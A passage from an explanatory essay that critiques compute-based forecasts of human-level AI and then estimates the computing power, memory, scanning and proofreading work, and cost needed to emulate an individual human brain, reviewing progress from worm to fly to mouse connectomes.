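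Kokotajlo has said that he put his own inputs into Cotra's spreadsheet soon after the report came out and got a median of around 2030. A critic asked why forecasters don't admit that their intuition comes first, if the same model can give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, but agreed that they still played a central role. Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in 2022, and wrote that the change came mostly from further thought and discussion rather than from events.

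### Alexander's defence and the reply to it

Alexander partly defends the anchors, arguing that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and that a forecast using only the medium horizon would have given almost the same date. He acknowledges that this may have been luck.

A critic replied in 2026 that averaging can't fix estimates produced by a bad method. If an economist's forecast for next year gave a 10% chance to the Second Coming and another 10% to aliens sharing their technology, the two extremes might cancel out, but nobody would trust the other 80%. On this view, an anchor that mostly counts computation done by worms should have made readers doubt the rest.

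The critic accepts that rough estimates often work. If five inputs are each wrong by about a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. But the forecaster has to know each input to within a factor of two. Cotra forecast prices well using years of data, but her forecast for algorithms, based on a few image classifiers, was poor. She had nothing to check her estimate of the compute requirement against.

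Alexander's defence is strongest on effective compute. Since 2020, AI has improved mostly through more compute and better algorithms, much as Cotra assumed, and correcting her growth rates gives a date for human-level AI that many forecasters now find reasonable. Their agreement doesn't confirm the date, because nobody has built human-level AI yet and the forecasters could also be wrong.

### Whether test-time compute was the predicted change

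Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find new approaches whose effect couldn't be expressed as a multiplier on compute. The main candidate since then is test-time compute, which means letting a trained model reason longer before it answers. Developers began using it heavily in 2024, and the length of tasks that AI could complete started to grow faster. Alexander doesn't count it as a new paradigm. He thinks its effect was too small to matter much in a forecast that covers twelve orders of magnitude.

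The 2026 reply disagrees, putting GPT-5's training compute at no more than about ten times GPT-4's, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. It credits test-time compute with much of the progress that training compute doesn't explain. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also judged that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model (the model produced by the main stage of training on text). It took this as some evidence that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, than from further pretraining.

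Cotra's measure leaves out the compute used to run a model. A model that generates 100 times as much reasoning for each problem can give better answers and needs about 100 times as much compute to run, but its training compute stays the same. A forecast that counts only training compute either omits the compute needed for those better answers or doesn't predict them at all.

But test-time compute has limits. One defender of Cotra pointed out that letting a model think for longer eventually costs more than hiring a person. Developers have also gone back to much larger training runs. GPT-6 Astra's 10^27 FLOP is about 50 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Forecasters now need to count test-time compute, but this is a smaller change than the one Yudkowsky described, because large neural networks and training compute still matter.

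Yudkowsky's broader prediction has held up better. He expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra's date, either because existing methods would pay off faster or because researchers would find new ones rather than wait until the 2050s. So far, most of the progress has come from existing methods. If a new paradigm arrives, Davidson's forecast would not cover it either, because his framework, as Open Philanthropy summarizes it, assumes that human-level AI comes from improving and scaling up current approaches.

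### Checks for other compute forecasts

A reader can test most compute-based forecasts with a calculator.

1. Multiply the yearly growth rates and compare the result with the total the forecaster uses. Make sure that no factor, such as run length, appears twice.

2. Work out what the forecast implies for this year and compare it with a real training run. Do this for price and spending separately as well, since Cotra's 2025 total was close even though both were off.

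3. Try each input at both ends of its plausible range. With physical compute growing 3.6× a year, algorithmic progress of 2× a year reaches 10^35 FLOP in 2033, and 6× reaches it in 2029. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticised Cotra for using single values for inputs like this one, which made her forecast overconfident. Her model gave only about an 8% chance that enough compute would be available by 2030.

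4. Look for limits on growth, and ask what evidence supports them.

5. Ask whether the inputs affect one another. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model investment in compute as a cause of algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips for experiments. Suppose growth in physical compute falls to 2× a year. If algorithms keep improving 3× a year, effective compute still grows 6×, and a tenfold gain takes 15 months. If algorithmic progress also falls to 2×, it takes 20 months. Past data can't easily settle which is more likely, since compute and the length of tasks that AI can complete both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025.

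6. Find out exactly what the forecaster is predicting. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 13% chance of AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or something comparably profound, by 2070. They gave less than 4% to AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year by the same date.

7. Check whether the forecaster is predicting test scores or effects on the world. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year in combined revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Cotra came third.

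## Calculating the hardware to run one person's brain emulation

The forecasts so far are for AI that can do what people in general can do. Emulating one particular person's brain takes far more computing power. Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the brain's abilities is 10^15 FLOP/s, while a moderately detailed emulation that updates every synapse at every step needs about 14,000 times as much.

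Emulating a person takes more computing power than matching human abilities because the emulation has to reproduce the person's brain cells and synapses. If millions of neurons recognise faces, a programmer who only wants that ability can replace them all with an image classifier. But those neurons may also store which faces this person knows and how they feel about them, and nobody knows how to transfer that information to a classifier.

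An emulation can leave out detail below some level. Software that emulates an old computer reproduces the processor and the memory but not the electrical currents inside them, because the currents affect the program only through the bits they represent. In their 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Turbulent fluids lack it, so small disturbances can change the whole flow. If brains lack it too, leaving out the fine detail would make the copy inaccurate, and emulation might be impossible in practice.

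### The estimates from 2008

The roadmap lists eleven possible levels of detail, from a few hundred functional modules down to quantum interactions. Most participants at the workshop that led to the roadmap expected the right level to be one of the three described above.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory | $1 million buys the speed (fast trend) | $1 million buys the speed (slow trend) |
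|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | When neurons fire, and the state of each synapse | 10^18 | 8 petabytes | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Also voltages, ion channels and currents in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 10 petabytes | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | Also concentrations of about a hundred chemicals in each part | 10^25 | 1,000 petabytes | 2044 | 2087 |

The fast trend assumes that a dollar buys ten times as much computing every 3.7 years, as Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for supercomputers. The slow trend uses 6.4 years, their figure for ordinary computers.

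Each speed is the number of things to track multiplied by the FLOP per update and the updates per second. The metabolome level has 10^18 quantities, each taking 1,000 FLOP 10,000 times a second, for a total of 10^25 FLOP per second. The first row mistakenly gives 10^18, but its inputs of 10^15 connections, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates a second multiply to 10^19. Sandberg and Bostrom call their figures debatable and note that an error of one order of magnitude moves a date by only about five years.

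### Testing the 2019 date

The 2019 date assumes that $1 million bought 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008. Three tenfold gains, at 3.7 years each, would then bring this to 10^18 FLOP/s in 11 years. A footnote to the 2008 figure cites Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that had just reached 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s. But Roadrunner cost about $100 million, so $1 million bought only about 1.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

| Hardware | What $1 million buys | Shortfall from 10^18 FLOP/s |
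|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner, 2008 | 1.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 60,000-fold |
| V100 chips, about 2019 | 10^16 | 100-fold |
| El Capitan, mid-2020s | 2.9 × 10^15 | 350-fold |
| H100 chips, 2026 | 2.9 × 10^16 | 35-fold |

The figure in the El Capitan row is the machine's speed, 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s, divided by $600 million, the typical price of such a machine according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Supercomputer speeds are for 64-bit numbers and the chip speeds are for 16-bit numbers, so the comparison favors the chips.

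The projection for 2019 was therefore off by a factor of at least 100, and most of the error came from its starting point. The same table implies that a project with $1 billion could have had 10^18 FLOP/s in 2008, but Frontier, the first supercomputer to reach that speed on the standard test, did so in 2022.

The 35-fold shortfall for 2026 understates the gap, because an H100 reaches 10^15 FLOP/s only on circuits designed to multiply large, dense grids of numbers, as language models do. Brain simulations mostly update separate cells and synapses, which uses the chip's general-purpose circuits. With 32-bit numbers, those circuits do about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so $1 million buys about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly 500 times too little. If performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, $1 million will buy 10^18 FLOP/s in about 2035 based on the grid-multiplying circuits and 2042 based on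 the general-purpose ones. The second date happens to match the roadmap's slow trend. Correcting the error in the table would delay both dates by another six years.

Memory is further behind. The 29 H100s that $1 million buys hold 2.3 terabytes, compared with the 8,000 terabytes in the table. A hundred V100s held 1.6 or 3.2 terabytes, depending on the version, so the amount of fast memory $1 million buys has hardly changed. Ordinary computer memory is much cheaper, but it can't supply data to these chips anywhere near full speed.

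### Two ways to model the whole brain

Zanichelli and colleagues made new estimates in 2025, using two models that they describe as reference points. Neither is meant as an upper limit.

The simpler model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each neuron has a single voltage, which rises when input arrives and otherwise falls back towards its resting value. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. This takes 4 to 40 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or at most about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons. A spike arriving at a synapse produces a current that rises and fades along a fixed curve. The model neuron has no dendrites and can't produce the bursts of spikes that many real neurons do.

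The more detailed model divides each neuron into five compartments, such as the cell body and four stretches of dendrite. Each compartment has its own voltage, and current flows between neighbours, so a cluster of inputs on one dendrite can have a strong local effect before the signal reaches the cell body. For each compartment, the program solves the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how sodium and potassium channels open and close as the voltage changes.

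Its synapses follow a model by Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram. Each synapse has a limited stock of transmitter. A spike uses up part of the stock, which takes time to recover, so a rapid series of spikes can have less and less effect. A spike can also temporarily increase the share of the stock that the next spike releases. The strength of the synapse therefore depends on the spikes of the last second or so, but it always returns to the same baseline.

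Here is the sum for the detailed model, with 170 trillion synapses and a step of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps a second:

- neurons: 86 billion × 345 FLOP × 10,000 = 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8 FLOP × 10,000 = 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- memory: 1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 16 bytes = 2.7 petabytes

The synapses account for 98% of the computation, so simplifying the neurons saves almost none of it. Following the fixed curve in the simpler model takes perhaps 4 FLOP per step, which still comes to 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. In their report's summary, Zanichelli and colleagues give about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes for a human brain.

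The number of H100s this takes depends on which part of the chip is the limit.

| Limit | H100s for real time |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, at the chip's advertised 10^15 FLOP/s | 14,000 |
| Arithmetic, on general-purpose circuits | 210,000 |
| Memory capacity, at 80 gigabytes a chip | 34,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, at 3.35 terabytes a second | 8 million |

Bandwidth is the largest constraint because the program reads all 2.7 petabytes 10,000 times a second. That would take eight million H100s, which have more than five times the computing power of Colossus 2. The program could use fewer chips if it computed several steps each time it loaded a synapse, but even a tenfold reduction would leave 800,000.

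### Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives

Nearly all of that work is unnecessary. If a synapse receives one spike a second, 9,999 of its 10,000 updates each second only record a slight recovery since the last step. In the Tsodyks–Markram model this recovery follows an exponential curve, so an event-driven simulation can skip those updates and calculate the synapse's state only when the next spike arrives.

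A single update now takes more arithmetic, about 100 FLOP instead of 8, because it involves several exponentials. But there are far fewer updates:

- one spike a second: 1.7 × 10^14 × 100 FLOP = 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s
- three spikes a second: 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s

At one spike a second, the computation for synapses falls 800-fold. Each synapse's current still has to fade smoothly between spikes, but the program can track the total current from all similar synapses on a compartment.

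The neurons still take 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s because their voltages change all the time, and this is now about 95% of the total. The whole simulation therefore needs only about 44 times less arithmetic than before. It would take roughly 5,000 H100s using their general-purpose circuits.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought event-driven simulation would be no faster, because their formula compares it with a program that updates every neuron at every step but handles synapses only when spikes arrive. If each neuron has 10,000 synapses and fires once a second, it receives 10,000 spikes a second. The program also takes 10,000 steps a second, so the two methods do similar amounts of work. Event-driven simulation saves a lot of work only when compared with a program that updates every synapse at every step, as in the 2025 scenarios.

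In practice, some of the saving disappears because one spike affects thousands of synapses scattered across memory, and GPUs are slow at scattered reads. Zanichelli and colleagues add that tracking so many events can cancel the benefit in dense networks that fire often. Some chips handle events directly, including those in Intel's Hala Point system at Sandia National Laboratories. Hala Point has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, but holding a human brain's synapses would take about 1,300 such systems.

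The neuron model now matters much more. Zanichelli and colleagues note that highly detailed models might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. With 500 compartments instead of five, the neurons alone would take about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, more than the whole original estimate. Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) reports that Israeli and Dutch researchers found that human neurons can perform more complex computations than those of other mammals. This makes it riskier to base the number of compartments on animal experiments, though it doesn't show that five are too few.

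Event-driven simulation doesn't reduce the memory required. The program must store every synapse, including inactive ones, so the emulation still needs 34,000 H100s.

### What plasticity adds

An emulation built on either model could hold a conversation only as well as someone who forgets everything within seconds, because neither model includes the lasting changes in synapses that store memories. The detailed model includes only short-term changes.

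Under the best-known rule for lasting change in synapses, a synapse grows stronger if its input arrives a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if it arrives just after. This takes little arithmetic because the program only has to apply the rule when spikes occur. If each update takes 100 FLOP and neurons fire once a second, the rule adds about 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

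The program has to store each synapse's recent activity and whether a change to the synapse is temporary or permanent. If this doubles the record for each synapse from 16 to 32 bytes, the total rises to 5.4 petabytes, which is the memory capacity of 68,000 H100s.

More realistic rules track the calcium inside each synapse, which controls whether the synapse strengthens or weakens. In simple versions, calcium decays exponentially, so the event-driven shortcut still works. If interactions with other molecules rule out the shortcut, the program has to keep updating every synapse. Reading and rewriting one 4-byte calcium value for every synapse 100 times a second would use the full memory bandwidth of about 41,000 H100s. At 1,000 updates a second, it would take about 400,000.

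Nobody yet knows which rule is accurate enough. Simple timing rules fail to reproduce some laboratory results, such as effects that depend on how often neurons fire.

### Chips and cost per hour

Two measures can reduce the memory. The first is to store most numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. Each synapse has 4 bytes that record where it connects, which can't shrink, and 28 bytes of other values, which can shrink to 14. That makes 18 bytes per synapse and 3.1 petabytes in total, which would fit in the memory of about 40,000 H100s.

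The second is to delete weak synapses. Real synapses vary widely in strength, and the weakest may contribute little. Deleting about half of all synapses would cut the number of chips to 20,000, and deleting three quarters would cut it to 10,000.

| Assumption | H100s | Cost per hour at $2 a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Delete three quarters of the synapses | 10,000 | $20,000 |
| Delete half | 20,000 | $40,000 |
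| Keep all, with 16-bit numbers | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Keep all, with 32-bit numbers for plasticity | 55,000 | $110,000 |

The lower figures are the least certain because nobody has tested deleting synapses on this scale in a biologically detailed model. Deleting weak synapses is also an odd way to save hardware when copying a person, since a weak synapse may be part of a memory. The last row may be more realistic than the third because lasting changes to synapses build up from many tiny ones, which 16-bit numbers can round to zero.

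These figures also assume that memory bandwidth is no longer a limit, but whether that holds depends on how often neurons fire. At one spike a second, reading and rewriting 18 bytes for each event takes the full bandwidth of about 1,800 H100s, or 6,000 to 18,000 H100s if scattered reads achieve only 10% to 30% of that bandwidth. At three spikes a second and the same efficiency, it takes 18,000 to 55,000, which could exceed the number needed for memory capacity.

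Running one emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, so $1 million would pay for 12 to 50 hours, and a full year would cost $175 million to $700 million. Buying the chips outright would cost $340 million to $1.4 billion. Colossus 2 could run roughly 40 to 150 such emulations if its chips have the same ratio of memory to speed as the H100. The Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation, estimates more cautiously that one human brain would need something like an entire data centre.

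Spending more on hardware wouldn't make the emulated person think much faster. All the chips must finish each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time before starting the next. With 20,000 H100s, computing the neurons takes about 11 microseconds per step, even with 16-bit numbers. The emulation could therefore run at no more than nine times human speed, even if communication between chips took no time. More chips would reduce the computing time but increase the communication.

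Different hardware could change this. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, reports on a chip designed to model brain structures in real time. It stores data and computes in the same memory array, which avoids the slow transfer of data to a separate processor. The reported speedup is relative to Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. An emulation would still need enough of these arrays to hold petabytes.

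### The largest simulations so far

Researchers have already simulated as many neurons as the human brain has. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented case, which ran 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons on 14,012 GPUs. Here it is beside some earlier simulations that the 2008 roadmap describes.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Time to simulate one second |
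|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion, simple | 10^15 | 50 days |
| Djurfeldt and colleagues, 2006 | 22 million, six compartments each | 11 billion | 99 minutes |
| Frye and colleagues, 2007 | 8 million, simple, with a learning rule | 50 billion | 10 seconds |
| Lu and colleagues | 86 billion, simple | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 seconds |

Izhikevich's simulation could run on only 27 processors because it regenerated its wiring instead of storing it. Sandberg and Bostrom considered this method unsuitable for emulation, since a program can't regenerate one person's wiring from a formula.

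Lu and colleagues' simulation ran more slowly when its neurons fired more often. One simulated second took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), an account of the same platform, states that no existing technology could simulate a near-complete human brain with realistic structure faster than real time.

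Their results also help check the cost estimate. At the highest firing rate, each GPU handled about 860 million arriving spikes per second of computing time. A real-time emulation on 40,000 H100s, with one spike a second at every synapse, would need each chip to handle about 4.2 billion per second, about five times as many, while also solving far more complicated neuron equations. The H100 is much faster than the 16-gigabyte cards that Lu and colleagues used, so this may be possible, but nobody has demonstrated it.

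The model also left a lot out. Its neurons averaged at most about 1,000 synapses each, compared with up to 10,000 in a real brain, because memory and communication were too slow for more. Signals crossed the simulated brain without synaptic delays. Synapses never changed with experience, and there were only four types of receptor. The program ran in steps of 1 millisecond, which produced errors of about 5% in the neurons' voltages after one simulated second.

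Later work has improved the tools more than the scale of simulations. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) covers building these networks across many GPUs, which must be done before a simulation can start. The Allen Institute describes models of particular mouse brain regions, including a 230,000-neuron column of the visual cortex.

### Why 86 billion neurons are not a copy of anyone

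Lu and colleagues based their model on scans of a co-author's brain, which they divided into 23,863 small blocks. The amount of grey matter in each block determined its number of neurons, and a scan of the nerve fibres gave the probability that neurons in one block connect to those in another. The program then drew the individual connections at random, so they don't copy the connections in that person's brain.

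Fewer than 1% of the possible pairs of blocks had any connection, which leaves about 4 million measured strengths. The model has 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 12 million per measurement. Repeating the random draw with the same scans would connect individual neurons differently and produce an equally valid model of the author. If memories depend on which particular neurons connect, neither network would contain the author's memories.

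The model did reproduce some of the author's brain activity. Lu and colleagues adjusted the synapse strengths of a smaller, 200-million-neuron version until its simulated blood flow followed a recording of the author at rest, reaching a correlation of 0.93. This mostly shows that the fitting worked, because the synapse strengths were repeatedly corrected against the same recording.

Lu and colleagues also tested the model on a task in which the author rated how pleasant 30 pictures were. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ones, which accounts for about a third of the variation. The model couldn't take pictures as input, so Lu and colleagues first had to record the author's brain during the task, work out what signals the visual area had received, and feed those into the model. It could therefore rate only pictures that the author had already seen in the scanner.

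Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a stricter test for an individual emulation: its activity should resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's, and it should keep most of that brain's memories and skills. A high correlation with one person's scan doesn't show that a model passes this test, because the model might fit a stranger's scan equally well.

Zanichelli and colleagues require a synapse-level wiring map before they call any model an emulation. By that standard, a much smaller model comes closer. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a model of a fruit-fly brain that the San Francisco company Eon Systems demonstrated in March 2026. It has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, connected as in a real fly's brain, and it makes a simulated body walk and groom itself. Its neurons are as simple as those in Lu and colleagues' model. Its synapses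 can't change either, so the fly can't form a memory. A human version would need equally detailed wiring measurements for more than 600,000 times as many neurons, and synapses that can change.

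## Obtaining the data from one person's brain

A laboratory could rent the tens of thousands of chips that a human emulation needs, but nobody has measured a person's brain in enough detail to build one. There is still no accurate model of even the whole roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. A single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but forty years later researchers still lack the data to set its neurons' parameters.

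Getting such data from a person would take five steps:

1. Preserve the brain with chemicals that fix the tissue in place.
2. Cut it into very thin slices, or swell it with a gel.
3. Photograph all of it at a resolution of about 15 nanometres, which is fine enough to show single synapses.
4. Trace every neuron through the images and list its connections.
5. Work out how each neuron and synapse behaves.

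The scan happens after death and destroys the brain, so if it misses a molecule that later turns out to matter, nobody can go back and measure it. Scanners for living brains are far too coarse. The best MRI shows detail down to about a tenth of a millimetre, and a cube of brain that wide holds roughly 140,000 synapses.

### How much data a brain holds

The wiring itself would fit in a small data centre. Naming one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits. Adding the synapse's strength, type and position on the receiving neuron brings the total to perhaps 100 bits per synapse:

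1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 100 bits ≈ 2 petabytes

The images take up far more space. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 litres, or 1.2 × 10^21 cubes measuring 10 nanometres on each side. At one byte per cube, the images would take up about one zettabyte (10^21 bytes). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes.

The images are about half a million times as large as the wiring data. They mostly show the insides of cells, which are needed only to follow a branch from one slice to the next. Using 15-nanometre cubes would cut the number of cubes by 70%, and AI compression has reduced the storage needed by up to 128-fold.

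### Slicing or swelling the brain

Ordinary light microscopes can't show anything smaller than about 200 nanometres, so most wiring maps come from electron microscopes. For the newest fruit-fly map, researchers cut a nervous system the size of a poppy seed into 66 pieces. They scanned the surface of each piece, shaved off an extremely thin layer and scanned again. Seven microscopes ran for a year, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*.

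In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so imaging one would take around 240,000 microscope-years, or 24 years with 10,000 microscopes.

Expansion microscopy gets around the resolution limit of light microscopes by making the tissue bigger. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies, then add water, which makes the tissue swell by up to about 20 times in each direction. At 20 times, details 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart. A whole human brain would swell to nearly ten cubic metres, so a laboratory would process it in small blocks.

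One expansion method, LICONN, took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that speed, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, longer than electron microscopy would need. Other light microscopes already capture images 56 times as fast, but not yet at the resolution needed to trace wiring. If engineers can combine that speed with LICONN's resolution, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years.

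Expansion also shows chemistry that electron microscopes miss, since different receptor proteins look alike in their grey images. Researchers can add fluorescent antibodies to the swollen tissue, each of which sticks to one kind of protein. They can label four to six kinds in one pass and about 20 over several passes. Each pass adds imaging time, and four passes over a human brain would take 64,000 microscope-years. Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of labels, which is more than the method can now provide.

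### Tracing the wiring

Software follows each neuron from image to image, but it can break one neuron into fragments or join two together, so people have to check its work. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* puts the human labour at 44 years for 166,700 fly neurons, or about half an hour per neuron.

Mammal neurons are bigger and have more branches. According to Schons, proofreading one mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, proofreading the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 3.4 trillion hours, or a year of full-time work for 1.7 billion people.

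Better software is quickly reducing the amount of human proofreading needed. Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, was trained on the shapes of thousands of checked neurons and rejects joins that would produce an implausible shape. Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. A human brain would still need about 43 billion hours of it.

The non-profit E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart before software traces them. Its method gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which antibodies stain in different colours. The software can then match two fragments by colour even if it has lost the branch between them. E11 Bio hopes to map a whole mouse brain this way. A human brain would require labelling more than a thousand times as many neurons.

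Schons gives these costs per neuron:

| Map | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|
| First worm map, 1986 | $16,500 |
| Recent maps of small animals | $100 |
| Mouse, proofreading alone | $1,000 |
| Mouse, for a total of about $1 billion | $10 |
| Human, for a total of about $1 billion | $0.01 |

If 40 hours of proofreading costs $1,000, one cent pays for 1.4 seconds. A billion-dollar map of a human brain would have a budget of about one cent per neuron, so it is possible only if people never proofread most of the neurons.

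### A cost estimate for one human brain

Suppose that proofreading does become that cheap and that the faster expansion microscopes work. A one-year scan with a single round of staining might then cost:

- microscopes: 16,000 × $250,000 = $4 billion
- laboratory work: 1.2 million blocks × 1.5 hours × $50 an hour = $90 million
- storage: 10 exabytes of compressed images for a year, at $20 per terabyte per month = $2.4 billion
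- tracing software: 10^21 cubes × 1,000 FLOP = 10^24 FLOP, or about $2 million on rented H100s
- proofreading: 86 billion neurons × $0.01 = $860 million

The total is about $7.4 billion. The computing for tracing costs almost nothing by comparison, since 10^24 FLOP is far less than it takes to train a current AI model. The proofreading figure is the most doubtful, because proofreading would cost $86 trillion at today's price for mouse neurons.

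Schons estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. Both his estimate and the one above assume that software does nearly all the proofreading. He scales up from a mouse brain at current prices for microscopes and storage, while the estimate above relies on a microscope that nobody has built. His figure is the safer one to use for a first attempt. Neither estimate includes the cost of practice runs on animals or of finding out how the synapses behave.

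### Progress by animal

The table shows the state of the research in late 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recording | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Whole nervous system, several individuals | About half the neurons at once, for minutes | Crawling and simple steering |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain, proofreading unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Some eye movements, and turning to follow a moving scene |
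| Fruit fly | 166,700 | Whole brain and nerve cord, both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons | Parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons | Activity in single regions |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully proofread | Tiny areas, in patients | Some features of brain scans, with wiring estimated from an MRI scan |

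The biggest advances since the 2025 report are in flies. *Nature* published a map of a fly's brain and nerve cord on 8 June 2026 (Neuroscience News, *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped*). *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps a male fly's brain and nerve cord. This second map is the largest complete one so far by number of neurons.

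Zebrafish may soon provide wiring and activity data from the same animal, which would be more useful for emulation. Researchers recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva while it did various tasks, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. Schons expected the finished map in 2026. In September, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) described the combined data as a preliminary release and the fully proofread map as still to come. The US National Institutes of Health is paying for a scan of about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

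Some demonstrations look more impressive than the published science. In 2024, a group at the University of California, Berkeley published a model based on the wiring of a whole fly brain. When the group fed simulated sugar signals to the model's taste neurons, its activity roughly matched recordings from real flies. But the group had to silence most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model can't learn or fly.

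Eon Systems' walking virtual fly is a company demonstration, and convincing walking doesn't prove that the brain model controls the body as a fly's brain would. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, software engineers have used the male fly's map to play the video game Doom. Because real flies don't play Doom, this can't test whether the model behaves like a real fly.

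### Working out what the neurons do

A complete wiring map still leaves a lot unknown, even in the worm. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons with light and measured how other neurons responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release molecules that reach cells they have no synapse with.

Modellers can correct for this by recording living neurons and adjusting the model until it matches. Recording every human neuron 200 times a second would produce 17 trillion measurements a second. The best optical recordings cover a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, which gives 860,000 times fewer measurements. They reach only a few millimetres into tissue, while electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain extremely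 difficult for the foreseeable future.

The alternative is to study small animals, in which researchers can measure both structure and activity, and learn to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules. They could then apply what they learn to a scan of a dead person's brain. Schons calls this approach speculative and says surprisingly few people are working on it.

He also expects modellers to fill the gaps by combining data from many brains. The first human emulations would then be generic. They might be able to talk and reason, but they wouldn't have any real person's memories.

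Copying an individual requires more accuracy, because the differences between individuals are small. Berg and colleagues' comparison of male and female flies gives some idea of the accuracy needed. Just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain are exclusive to males or differ in form between the sexes, and about 12% differ in wiring. These neurons help produce behaviours as different as courtship and egg-laying. A map could be 95% accurate and still get such behaviours wrong if its errors were in these neurons.

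Memory raises the same problem. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) point out that a map of a fly larva's brain seems to have missed some synapses. If synapses store memories, similar omissions in a map of a person's brain could erase or distort some of the emulation's memories. How many would be lost depends on how widely the brain spreads each memory, which nobody can yet determine for a particular person.

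### Why fixed synapses are not enough

A scan records the synapses at one moment. If the emulation keeps them fixed, it may behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it can't form a friendship or get over a loss. Someone could tell it every morning that its mother had died, and it would be news each time. The first conversation would have changed the original person, so the two would soon have little in common beyond their past.

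Severe amnesia does not show that a brain can work with every synapse fixed. After brain surgery in 1953, the American patient Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new events, yet he kept his intelligence and most of his older memories. But he could still learn new movements, such as tracing a star while looking in a mirror, so many of his synapses were still changing. Real synapses also adjust to stop neurons from becoming too active or too quiet, and a model with every synapse fixed lacks this correction.

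The emulation therefore needs rules for how synapses change, and these are hard to measure. To learn a rule, a researcher must know what state a synapse was in, what signals it received and how it had changed hours or days later. Microscopes that can show this detail destroy the tissue, so a researcher can observe each synapse only once. Methods that leave a brain alive can't follow all its synapses for days.

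Researchers could grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them, preserve them after a set time and examine their molecules. Each measurement might cost $30 to $100, after one to three months for the neurons to mature. The total depends on how complicated the rules are:

- 1,000 types of neuron × 1,000 conditions = 1 million measurements, or up to $100 million
- 1,000 types × 1,000 types of partner × 100 conditions = 100 million measurements, or $3 billion to $10 billion

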